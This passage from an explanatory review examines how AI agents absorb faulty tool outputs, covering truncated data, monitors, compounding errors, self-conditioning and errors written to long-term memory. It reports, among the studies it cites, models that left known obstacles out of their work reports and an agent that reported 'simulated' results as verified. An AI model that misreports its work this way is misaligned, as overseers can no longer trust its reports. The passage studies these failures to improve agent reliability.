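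The monitor averaged 6.4 model calls per run, mostly to review steps, compared with the agent's 11 steps. Some of the improvement may come from a stronger model's advice rather than from the checks. However, the recalculation stage misread some tasks, such as those asking for a converted total, and rejected correct answers, so a better version could improve results further.

With the monitor in place, the fabrication rate fell by about half for the eight other faults combined, from roughly 13.5% to 6.9%, but by only about a sixth for partial success. Partial success accounted for 15% of the faulted runs but nearly half of the remaining fabrications.

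### Why the truncated total passes

The monitor compares an answer with the tool outputs, and the $32,000 agrees with them. Let *R* be the set of all rows, *Q* the set that reached the agent, and *xᵢ* the revenue in row *i*. The user asked for the sum over *R*, but the code can compute only the sum over *Q*:

sum over *Q* = 32,000

sum over *R* = 32,000 + 16,750 = 48,750

The missing $16,750 is in rows that neither the agent nor the monitor received. Stage 3 adds up the rows in *Q*, gets 32,000 and finds no mismatch. Stage 4 finds that the answer gives a total revenue figure, as the user asked. The answer is grounded in its inputs, but it is wrong because they were incomplete.

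The same check would reject the correct answer, $48,750, if the agent guessed it, because the retrieved rows add up to a different total.

The step-by-step review rarely helped either, because it starts only after an error appears, and a truncated result contains no error. The full monitor took no action in 224 of its 324 partial-success runs.

### Written reasoning and instructions to be honest

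Kaynar and colleagues also ran the agents without written reasoning, so they went straight from a tool output to the next action. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% after partial success, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5%. Reasoning therefore seems to have turned potential fabrications into honest failures without helping agents find the right answer, perhaps because an agent that writes that a result looks incomplete can then act on it.

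A model trained to reason at length is not necessarily safer. Kraishan paired three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models stated doubts about faulty results 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without reasoning and graded their final answers, while Kraishan compared separately trained models and counted only stated doubts. A reasoning model that noticed a fault and worked around it without comment would therefore count as not noticing.

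Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. Overall fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. The instruction worked best when the tool had returned an explicit error. Fabrication after permission errors fell from 15% to 6%, while after partial success it went from 38% to 40%. The agent that reported $32,000 had obtained every row from a tool and didn't know that any were missing, so it was not disobeying such an instruction.

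Telling agents to look for problems did not help in Kraishan's test either. Two Claude models detected 59.6% of the false results when instructed to check briefly whether each result was as expected, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. This result comes from one wording and one family of models, so a more specific instruction might do better.

An agent can also know about an obstacle and leave it out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests these models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in its section "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), lists the finding that both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

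Omitting a known problem differs from silent ingestion because a model that has encountered a missing file has the information it needs to report it honestly. An instruction can therefore plausibly change what the model writes. According to OpenAI, instructions added in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. This is consistent with Kaynar and colleagues' results, in which the honesty instruction helped with visible errors but not with truncated data. A newer, more capable model evidently does not always report problems more openly.

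### Signals that data is complete

The harness or the agent needs information about the missing rows to detect truncation. There are four common ways to provide this information.

A row count is the most direct way to detect an incomplete result. If the full table has 20 rows and the tool returns 10 of them along with `"returned": 10, "total": 20`, ordinary code can compare the two numbers before the model reads anything. The total has to come from the database, because software that counts the rows after cutting them will report a total of 10.

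An end marker is a fixed line or symbol that the sender writes last, so it is missing if the connection drops partway through a file. Some formats have one built in. A JSON list that breaks off in the middle lacks its closing bracket, and a format check will reject it. But if a tool selects only the first ten rows and then writes them out as JSON, the list is valid and passes the check. An end marker also does not reveal rows missing from the middle.

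A checksum is a short code calculated from the whole content. The sender calculates it before transmission, and the harness recalculates it on arrival. Even a single missing row or altered number will almost certainly change the result. The comparison does not detect truncation that happened before the sender calculated the code, and a checksum of the full file cannot be used to verify a deliberate excerpt.

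The last option is an explicit flag, such as `"incomplete": true`, which is simple to add and easy for a model to understand. Vercel recommends a version of this, advising that a notice be added whenever the harness shortens an output. The flag works only if the component that cuts the data can detect that it did so. A harness that enforces a token limit always can, but a database client that loses its connection may not be able to.

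Kaynar and colleagues tested none of these four signals. The closest evidence comes from their comparison of returned content and from Kraishan's comparison of faults with and without an error message. In both, agents did much better when the text itself revealed the failure. An incomplete result with a flag is a harder case than either, because the agent still has ten plausible rows and can add them up anyway. In the overreliance study, labeling search results by reliability had only a small effect, so agents may also ignore a flag.

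The harness can act on the signal itself instead of relying on the model. If the counts differ, it can fetch the remaining rows, or withhold the partial result and return an error. Returning an error makes a silent fault visible. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, the fabrication rate was 35.2% with silent faults and 16.0% with visible ones. Returning an error would be too strict for tasks where part of the data is enough, such as finding one example of a late delivery, so the rule has to depend on whether the answer needs every row.

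For a simple total, the agent can also have the database compute the sum. The query then returns a single row, which the study's fault could not degrade. This protects against losses between the database and the agent, but if half of the sales never reached the database, both the sum and a row count from the same table will be wrong.

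## How one false input affects later steps

An agent that adopts a false tool output usually still has work to do. The output stays in the context for later steps, and a summary or a long-term record can carry it further. It can then cause harm in three ways, shown here with invented examples:

- Later steps compute from the false value. The warehouse agent reads a count of 52 oak chairs when there are only 22. It assigns 40 to Leeds, subtracts, and offers the other 12 to a shop in York. Its arithmetic is correct, and the warehouse is 30 chairs short.
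- The presence of errors makes new errors more likely, an effect known as self-conditioning. An agent copies 300 delivery notes into a spreadsheet and swaps the day and month in a few early ones. The later notes don't depend on those dates, but with its own mistakes in the context the agent swaps more and more of them.
- The agent acts in a way that is costly to undo. It pays a non-refundable deposit for a van and emails the customer a delivery date. When the true count arrives, it can correct its notes but cannot recover the deposit or unsend the email.

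### The compounding model

The simplest model of a long task assumes that each of *n* steps succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and that any error ruins the task. Then

P(all *n* steps correct) = *p*ⁿ

An agent that is right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error in about 37% of attempts. Solving for *n* gives the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to *s*:

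*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model has an even chance of completing about 7 steps without an error at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the formula behind these figures to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

Real agents can recover from errors, which the formula does not account for. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly, corrupted one step of the written reasoning and had the model continue from there. The models corrected the error in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45%, and followed it to a wrong answer in 28%. These figures rely on a judge model. Scoring with fixed rules instead gave 43% wrong answers, but under both methods most of the errors did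 not lead to a wrong answer.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that an error at one step raised the chance of an error at the next. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that gap probably reflects how difficult the edits were, since a hard edit is likely to fail more than once.

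Wang and colleagues also sketch a model that includes recovery. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step:

- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*;
- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability *r*;
- a contaminated run fails for good with probability *b*.

In the paper's example, *q* is 0.03 and *b* is 0.05. Without recovery, about 11% of runs have not failed after 100 steps and 5% are clean, the same share of clean runs that the compounding model gives (0.97¹⁰⁰). If *r* is 0.25, about 64% have not failed and 58% are clean, even though new errors arise at the same rate.

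The recovery rate of a real agent is hard to estimate. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tried to estimate error severity and recovery rate by fitting a model, but found that the scoring rule, rather than the data, determined both estimates. A more direct method is to compare an agent's accuracy when it is given a correct history with its accuracy when it works from the history it produced itself. The difference is the accuracy lost to earlier mistakes.

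### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names one or more words, and the model adds their values to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57.

When models had to answer without written reasoning, all but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Models were nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding numbers when they did each separately, so the difficulty came from keeping the total up to date.

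Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose what share of them were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model changed the total by the right amount, even if the previous total was false. For example, if the previous total was a false 60 and the model correctly added 5 to get 65, the turn counted as correct. This scoring excludes errors carried forward from earlier turns.

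Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they too became less accurate when the history contained errors. Scale therefore nearly eliminated the effect of length, at least for 100 turns, but did not prevent self-conditioning. The researchers suggest that this happens because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and that another mistake is the most likely continuation of a history full of them.

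The researchers read annotated records of failed agent runs to look for the effect in more realistic tasks. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures depend on their judgement of what counts as similar, and in many of the cases the agent repeated an action that had already failed.

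### What reduces self-conditioning

| Change | Effect in the running-total task |
|---|---|
| Larger model | More turns without an error, but errors in the history still lowered accuracy |
| Model trained to reason (Qwen3) | Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong |
| Instruction to reason step by step (Gemma3) | Accuracy still fell as errors increased |
| Instruction to recheck the total at every turn | Gemma3 improved at first, then collapsed sooner as the checks filled its context window; Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved |
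| Majority vote over several answers (Gemma3 12B) | Slight improvement |
| Only the most recent turns kept (Gemma3 12B) | Large improvement, greatest with the shortest history |

A shorter history helps here because the model needs only the latest total. It removes old mistakes from the context, but if the latest total is false, the model still builds on it. Many real tasks, unlike this one, also depend on details from much earlier.

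The result for reasoning models may not hold for other tasks. Their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, which suggests that they recalculated each total from the words in the conversation. An agent cannot do that if its harness has cleared the original data. The harness in the experiment also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped by making each turn more independent.

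*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in a reasoning model's context can lower its accuracy, even when it is told to check for them. In the study, 11 models received hard problems along with one or two wrong solutions, which they were told to check before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%, but GPT-5's only from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's did not change. The strongest models seem much less vulnerable, although GPT-5 lost about six points on the 2025 problems.

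Telling the models that a solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle, their new answers were still structured like the wrong one. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. Models trained to spot and correct inserted mistakes often repeated their own errors after catching them.

Errors in an agent's context affect how it should retry a task. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its own solution. Accuracy rose steadily when the model made independent attempts and took a majority vote, because no attempt had another's errors in its context.

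### Losing count

Sometimes a false value spreads without causing any new mistakes. In Serval's bookkeeping experiment, irrelevant text made a small model lose count, though its sums stayed mostly correct. In a follow-up, Serval changed the count in one of the model's replies, at about step 100, to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model was correctly adding one each time, so comparing each reply with the previous one would not have revealed the error.

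When Serval put the true count before every later record, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. A single reminder was much less reliable. In a version with irrelevant text before each record, Serval gave the true count once, immediately after the model's first mistake. Of the 15 runs with a mistake, 4 recovered and stayed right, 5 recovered and then went wrong again, 5 never recovered, and 1 ended too soon to tell. Evidently, a model can still follow a false value in its history after it has been given the correct one.

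Without added text, Serval's model kept count for all 400 steps, while models of similar size lost track of the running total in Sinha and colleagues' task within a few turns. These results are compatible because Serval's task only required adding one, which is much easier than looking up a number and adding it, as Sinha and colleagues' task required.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested a harder bookkeeping task. An agent based on gpt-oss-120b used 196 tool calls to run MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. The model had to carry four large numbers from each round to the next, and a single wrong digit would make the final code wrong.

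The model got the code right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one, or 62%. At 99% accuracy per step, the compounding formula gives 14%. It gives 62% at 99.75% accuracy, so this result doesn't refute it. Another 71 runs produced no code, and nearly half of those stopped within the first 24 calls. Some were development runs that the researchers aborted, so the true success rate is between 20% and 62%.

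In the failed runs, the model passed a wrong number to a tool, and everything after that was wrong too, even though the tools worked correctly. In seven long runs, the model also lost track of the round and jumped from 39 to 48, which never happened in a successful run.

In another version, a second model replaced the tools and did each calculation three times, and a majority vote decided the result. Voting removed almost all arithmetic errors. It could not correct a false number that the first model had passed on, because all three attempts started from that number.

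The agent also depended on its own earlier reasoning. When the service removed that reasoning from the context, runs usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. Clearing the history to counter self-conditioning is therefore risky, because it may delete text the agent needs to continue.

Carried errors are also common in more realistic work. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, between 52% and 69% of models' failures were specific to long tasks, with GPT-5.4 at the lower end. In the largest group of these failures, a step was correct in itself but used a wrong earlier result. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how this can produce work that is consistent throughout but wrong, such as an analysis based on the wrong column of a table.

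### Contrary evidence and lasting effects

Agents often have the information they need to stop an error. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. In the larger of their two collections, the fault that led to failure typically appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

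An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. The agent usually changed its next action but kept the underlying belief, so the same problem came back. The researchers judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated the error after being returned to that state.

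Claude annotated these runs, and the study reports no human check of the annotations. The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents use such evidence and still succeed.

It also cannot show how often errors cause lasting damage, since agents changed no outside system in 92 of the runs. Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a run from another test, in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", a change that resetting its context would not have undone. It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

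Missing information can do as much harm as false information. If a payment succeeds but the confirmation is lost, an agent that assumes the payment failed may pay again. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. One remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. In another benchmark they cite, adding a key to every request reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%.

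### A mathematical limit on accumulated errors

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) are more reassuring in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They conclude that errors in a chain of tool calls grow at a steady, predictable rate, not exponentially.

They give each response a distortion score between 0 and 1:

Δ = (1 − λ) × *F* + λ × *E*

*F* measures how far the facts in the response differ from those in a reference answer. It is 0 if they all match and 1 if none do. *E* measures the difference in meaning between the two texts by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The researchers choose λ, the weight given to *E*. The total distortion after *T* tool calls, *D*(*T*), is the sum of the scores.

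The proof assumes that the influence of each response fades. If two runs are identical up to some point and then differ, the gap between their scores *k* steps later can be at most αβᵏ⁻², where *k* is at least 2, α is at most 1 and β is less than 1. This limit applies to a simple chain, where each response directly influences only one later query. At β = 0.7, the limit shrinks by 30% with every step.

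The argument then has three steps:

1. After each call, calculate the expected final distortion given everything so far. This running forecast is a martingale, which means that its next change is zero on average.
2. Because influence fades, a single response can change the forecast by at most 1 + *C*, where *C* = α / (1 − β).
3. Azuma's inequality, a standard result about martingales with limited changes, then bounds the final total. With probability at least 1 − η,

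*D*(*T*) − E[*D*(*T*)] ≤ (1 + *C*) × √(2*T* ln(1/η))

The expected total distortion over *T* calls, E[*D*(*T*)], grows at most in proportion to *T*, and deviations above it grow only with the square root of *T*. In tests with three small models, total distortion rose by about 0.5 per call over chains of 10 to 60 calls.

The scoring limits the total to linear growth, because no step can score more than 1 and so the total can never exceed *T*. An agent that gave completely wrong answers from the second call onwards would score *T* − 1, which is also linear. The measure could not show exponential growth even if the real damage, such as money lost, grew exponentially.

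The limit on deviations is also too loose to be useful for short chains. With β = 0.7, α = 1 and a probability of 95%, it allows the total after 10 calls to be 33.5 above its expected value, although the total cannot exceed 10. The permitted deviation falls below *T* only after 112 calls, and the longest chains in the tests had 60. The paper's graphs use a much smaller correction for dependence between steps, which the theorem does not prove.

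### When errors reinforce each other

The assumption that a step's influence fades fails if an early error persists. In an extreme hypothetical case, an agent has an even chance of getting the first step right, and every later step copies the first. After *T* steps, each run has a total distortion of either 0 or *T*. At 60 steps the average across runs is 30, which fits a steady rise of 0.5 per step, but every run is 30 away from that average. Deviations grow in proportion to *T* instead of its square root.

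Serval's count behaved much like this, as the added error of ten remained in full up to 20 steps later. Self-conditioning also fits the assumption poorly, because each new error can cause others and so renew the first error's influence.

Fan and colleagues support their assumption by showing that the scores of nearby steps were correlated in a pattern that fits a β of 0.68 to 0.71. But they built the chains with β, the probability that each new query would depend on earlier responses, set to 0.7, so the fit may reflect that choice rather than how errors behave in agents. An error's influence could plausibly fade when each call looks up a mostly separate fact, but this is much less plausible when the agent keeps a running balance or follows a plan.

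### The 80% fall in distortion

Fan and colleagues score distortion using a weight, λ, that shifts the score from counting only mismatched facts (λ = 0) to counting only differences in meaning (λ = 1). Changing λ changes the score without correcting any of the agent's answers. They also report that giving more weight to meaning reduces distortion by about 80%, with Mistral-7B's total after 30 calls falling from 27.06 when λ was 0 to 5.07 when it was 1. "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" have similar embeddings, so a dangerous error can add little to the score when λ is 1.

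The paper's other figures also suggest a change of measure. Equal weights should give a score of about 16.1, halfway between the two extremes. Mistral-7B scored close to that, at 15.89, in a separate test of 30 calls that apparently used equal weights.

That test also varied how often the tools returned corrupted data. Raising the noise level from 0 to 0.2 changed the score only from 15.89 to 15.96. Fan and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but the score may be bad at detecting false inputs. The paper defines its reference as a set of true facts, but according to the software's description, these come from the model's own response at a low temperature, which makes it choose its most likely words. A mistake the model makes consistently would then count as correct. The software also treats phrases of two or more words as facts, so a change in wording can count as an error.

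### When to return to the sources

Fan and colleagues advise agents to return to authoritative sources about every nine steps. They get this number by calculating when an error's influence falls below 5%:

ln(0.05) / ln(0.7) ≈ 8.4, rounded up to 9.

Both the 5% threshold and the β of 0.7 are the paper's own choices, and it does not test how often an agent should return to its sources. The formula also produces odd results when errors last longer. The recommended wait before a check is 29 steps at β = 0.9 and becomes infinite as β approaches 1. This is because the formula calculates how long an error takes to fade without help, and a check is least useful once the error has faded.

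A better interval would depend on how often errors occur and what they cost. Suppose an error enters with a small probability *q* at each step and lasts until the agent next checks its sources. If the agent checks every *m* steps, an error lasts about *m*/2 steps on average. If a check costs *c* and each step affected by an error costs *h*, the average cost per step is roughly

*c*/*m* + *qhm*/2

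This is lowest when *m* = √(2*c*/*qh*). With one error per 100 steps and a check that takes as much work as two wasted steps, the agent should check every 20 steps. If errors are four times as common, it should check every 10.

The calculation assumes that a check removes the error completely. Serval's single reminders often failed to do this, so the harness may need to remove the false value or keep restating the true one. Wang and colleagues describe a system that stores a task's state outside the model's context and updates it with facts checked against the environment before each planning decision.

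Checking at a fixed interval is also unsuitable for actions that are hard to undo. If the warehouse agent checks the stock every 20 steps but pays the van deposit at step 12, the next check comes too late. The harness should require a fresh count immediately before the payment, even if the agent checked recently.

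## Deciding what to write to long-term memory

A false tool output that stays in the context can mislead the agent only until the session ends. If the agent also writes it to long-term memory, later sessions can rely on it, usually without access to the conversation or tool output it came from. Checking information before writing it to memory is therefore especially valuable, but in most cases the model that has just accepted the information also decides whether to keep it.

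### Four ways to write a record

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Channel | What triggers the write | Who judges the content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something | Nobody; the agent stores what the instruction states | A manager writes "Remember that the Leeds van leaves at 7" |
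| Standing policy in the system prompt (the developer's instructions) | Any text that arrives during a task | The model, by comparing the text with the policy | The stock tool returns a count, and the model considers it worth keeping |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model that writes the summary, guided by the compaction prompt | The stored summary includes "52 oak chairs in stock" |
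| Finished task turned into a procedure | A feature of the work, such as a new workflow, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user | The agent's model, which decides whether the steps are worth reusing | After booking a delivery, the agent saves the steps it took |

Dash and colleagues call the first channel a direct write and the other three inferred writes, because in those three the model's own reasoning determines what is stored. The trigger defines the channel, regardless of content, so a user's request that the agent save its steps as a procedure counts as an explicit instruction.

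Standing policies are often vague. Dash and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, whose prompt tells the model to save relevant or important information. The prompt in *Uni-Mem* (2026) is more exact. It requires the model to search the store and read the results before writing anything, to change an existing record only when the current messages explicitly correct it, and to "capture every fact the conversation states". These rules help prevent duplicates and expose contradictions with older records, but a false statement about a new subject satisfies all of them.

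Errors in a stored procedure can do more harm than errors in a stored fact, because the agent carries out the steps. Some agents revise their procedures after each use. According to Dash and colleagues, these agents treat every step that ran without an error message as validated, so a wrong step that produces no error message stays in the procedure and later revisions build on it. Attackers can exploit all four channels, but ordinary mistakes enter through them too.

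### Errors in extracting facts

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, measured how often memory systems make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. They generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 simulated users whose jobs, health and tastes change over the years. The smaller of their two datasets has about 30,000 rounds of dialogue and a list of 14,948 facts that a system should store. People checked more than half of that dataset's sessions and judged 95.7% of the annotations correct.

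The conversations also contain distractors, false statements that the assistant makes in passing and the user neither confirms nor denies. A good system ignores them. After each session, GPT-4o compared what the system had stored with the list.

| System | Listed facts stored | Accuracy of stored records | Distractors ignored | Updates made correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% |
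| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% |

In one example, a user said that a new fascination with parrots had made her reconsider her dislike of them, and the system stored "Dislikes parrots". In another, the assistant misremembered the name of a user's friend as Mark. The user gave the right name, Joseph, but the system stored Mark.

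Most failed updates were omissions. The systems rarely replaced an old fact with a wrong new one (at most 1.2% of cases), but they often left the old fact in place. One reason is that they had never stored the original fact, so they had nothing to update.

The distractor column needs to be read together with the first one, because a system that stored nothing would ignore every distractor. Memobase ignored the most distractors but also stored the fewest facts. *MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for a model trained specifically to extract memories, which stored 96.6% of the listed facts but ignored only 19.2% of the distractors, storing about 81% of them. (The paper's table marks a low score on this measure as good, but its figures for the other systems match those in *HaluMem*, where a high score is good.) MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, contributed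 to both studies, and its products did best on most measures.

Omissions were also the most common error in *TRUSTMEM* (2026), which trained a system to check each memory update. A judge model found a major omission in 8.08% of the system's updates, a distorted fact in 0.14% and an invented one in 0.01%. These rates cannot be compared with the much higher error rates in *HaluMem*, because they count only major errors per update and come from a small judge model.

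Distortions are rarer but harder to notice. *MemDoctor* (2026) inserted errors into an agent's memory and traced their effects on its final answers. Distorted values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 80% of these values were still in memory at the end of the dialogue. The agent cited the distorted record in 97% of its wrong answers, so those answers looked well supported. Distortions raised the failure rate by 10 points when other records or images contained the right information, and by 68 points when none did.

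### Guesses that become facts

A record can also be wrong because it presents information as more certain than it was in the source. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 records that two memory systems had written from long conversations. In one conversation, Sharon Brown was described as aspiring to set up a sports academy and, separately, as having supportive friends. According to the stored record, she was actively building the academy and her friends supported this effort. Both claims have some basis in the conversation, but it doesn't support either of them.

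The systems attached citations to each record, but the cited passages did not support nearly half of the records. When Liu and Zhao searched the rest of the earlier conversation, they found enough support for about 60% of these. Of the 391 records they could reach a verdict on, 78 (20%) remained unsupported or contradicted. Models supplied most of the labels, and human reviewers agreed with 96% of the sample they checked.

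Rewriting stored records makes them more likely to misstate whether an event was planned, uncertain or real. Liu and Zhao followed records through repeated rounds of consolidation, in which a model merges and rewrites what is in the store. When Qwen wrote the records, 12.0% contained this error after the first extraction and 92.6% did after the fourth round. The set of records changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase.

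*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested what happens when an agent acts on such records. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, read conversations in which somebody mentioned that a colleague, Alice, had become an administrator. Her access had since been reduced. When the conversation included the reduction, both products updated the record and the agent granted none of the 16 requests it should have refused or limited. When the reduction happened outside the conversation, both products kept an unqualified statement that Alice had been promoted, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

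Models wrongly granted far fewer requests when the memory record was hedged. All five models that Kwon tested wrongly granted 81% of requests when the record was "Alice's clearance is admin". When it was "Alice is probably an admin", two Claude models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. But the extraction step usually removed the hedge. Each of the four extraction models Kwon tried turned at least four of five hedged remarks into plain facts.

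Instructing the extraction model to preserve doubts reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10%, mostly because the agent referred more requests to a person. The instruction did not make the agent more hesitant about statements that were originally confident. The tests were small and constructed, so they do not show how often the problem occurs in real use. The instruction also depends on the source expressing some doubt, and a tool output such as `{"item": "oak chair", "count": 52}` contains none.

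### Lessons from finished tasks

Turning finished tasks into reusable lessons can lower an agent's performance even when every task was solved correctly. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. Each puzzle requires the solver to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. The model then updated a store of written lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles.

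Testing only puzzles that a model has just solved exaggerates such a drop, since it might not solve all of them again. In a fairer test, with ten runs on 33 puzzles, average accuracy still fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. Repeated updating seems to be the main cause, because the model continued to solve every puzzle when it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions in a single update.

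The researchers then restricted what the model could do when it updated its memory:

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons while seeing the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original task records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

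The model wrote faulty lessons when it combined different kinds of puzzles or didn't specify when a lesson applied. In a simulated household, for example, general lessons from moving objects misled the agent when it had to clean an object first.

Stronger models showed a similar pattern, although memory could still help them. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 40% of puzzles without memory, 58% at its best with memory, and 48% after 400 steps. GPT-5.5 solved 78% without memory, 80% at its best with memory, and 68% after 400 steps. Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend that agents keep the original records and write lessons only selectively. They acknowledge that the original records grow without limit, so an agent cannot rely on them alone indefinitely.

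### Scoring records before they enter

A developer can add a gate, a step that accepts or rejects each proposed record. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, propose one that gives a candidate record *m* a weighted score:

*S*(*m*) = *w*₁*U* + *w*₂*C* + *w*₃*N* + *w*₄*R* + *w*₅*T*

The weights add up to 1, and each factor lies between 0 and 1:

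- *U*, usefulness, is a language model's rating of how likely the record is to help later.
- *C*, confidence, is the overlap between the record's wording and the most similar passage in the conversation. It uses ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.
- *N*, novelty, is high if the record differs in meaning from everything in the store.
- *R*, recency, starts at 1 and halves about every 69 hours.
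- *T*, type, is higher for lasting information, such as a preference, than for a passing state.

The gate admits the record if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers chose the weights and the threshold by trying many combinations on labelled conversations, and the best threshold was 0.55.

Suppose the warehouse agent reads the outdated stock count and writes "We have 52 oak chairs in stock". It then proposes the same sentence as a memory. With equal weights of 0.2 and some plausible scores, the calculation is:

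| Factor | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Confidence | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Novelty | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Recency | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Type | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Total | | 0.76 |

The gate admits the false record easily. Confidence is at its maximum because the record copies the conversation word for word, and the gate cannot detect the error in the conversation. If the agent instead proposed the true sentence, "We have 22 oak chairs in stock", six of its seven words would match the conversation. Its confidence would be 0.86 and its total 0.73, slightly below the false record's total.

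The sum also lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another. Even if confidence were 0, the total would be 0.56, still above the threshold. A developer who wanted to exclude unsupported records would need a separate minimum for confidence.

### What the score predicts

On 225 test candidates, the gate had a precision of 0.417, which means that 41.7% of the records it admitted were ones it should have admitted. Its recall was 0.972, so it admitted 97.2% of the records it should have. F1 combines the two:

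F1 = 2 × 0.417 × 0.972 / (0.417 + 0.972) = 0.583

The best earlier system in the comparison, A-mem, scored 0.541. Admitting nearly everything also scores well on this test. In a separate analysis of 100 candidates, 36 belonged in memory. Admitting all 100 gave an F1 of 0.529, and the 0.55 threshold raised it to 0.571. At that threshold, the gate rejected 17 candidates, 2 of them wrongly, and wrongly admitted 49 others.

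The paper also reports F1 scores of 0.482 for personal conversations and 0.338 for professional ones, which together make up the same 225 candidates. The F1 for a whole set always lies between the F1 scores of its two parts, so the overall score of 0.583 must come from different settings or a different run.

Removing the confidence factor lowered F1 by only 0.015, while removing type lowered it by 0.107. The benchmark's labels depend on whether later tasks need a record, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues describe wrongly admitted records as ones that "will never be referenced". A false record can therefore count as a correct admission if the user later asks about its subject, and a true one can count as a mistake if it is never needed. Because the test measures how well the gate predicts which records will be needed, and is a poor measure of whether they are true, the small drop from removing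 confidence doesn't show that checking for support is pointless.

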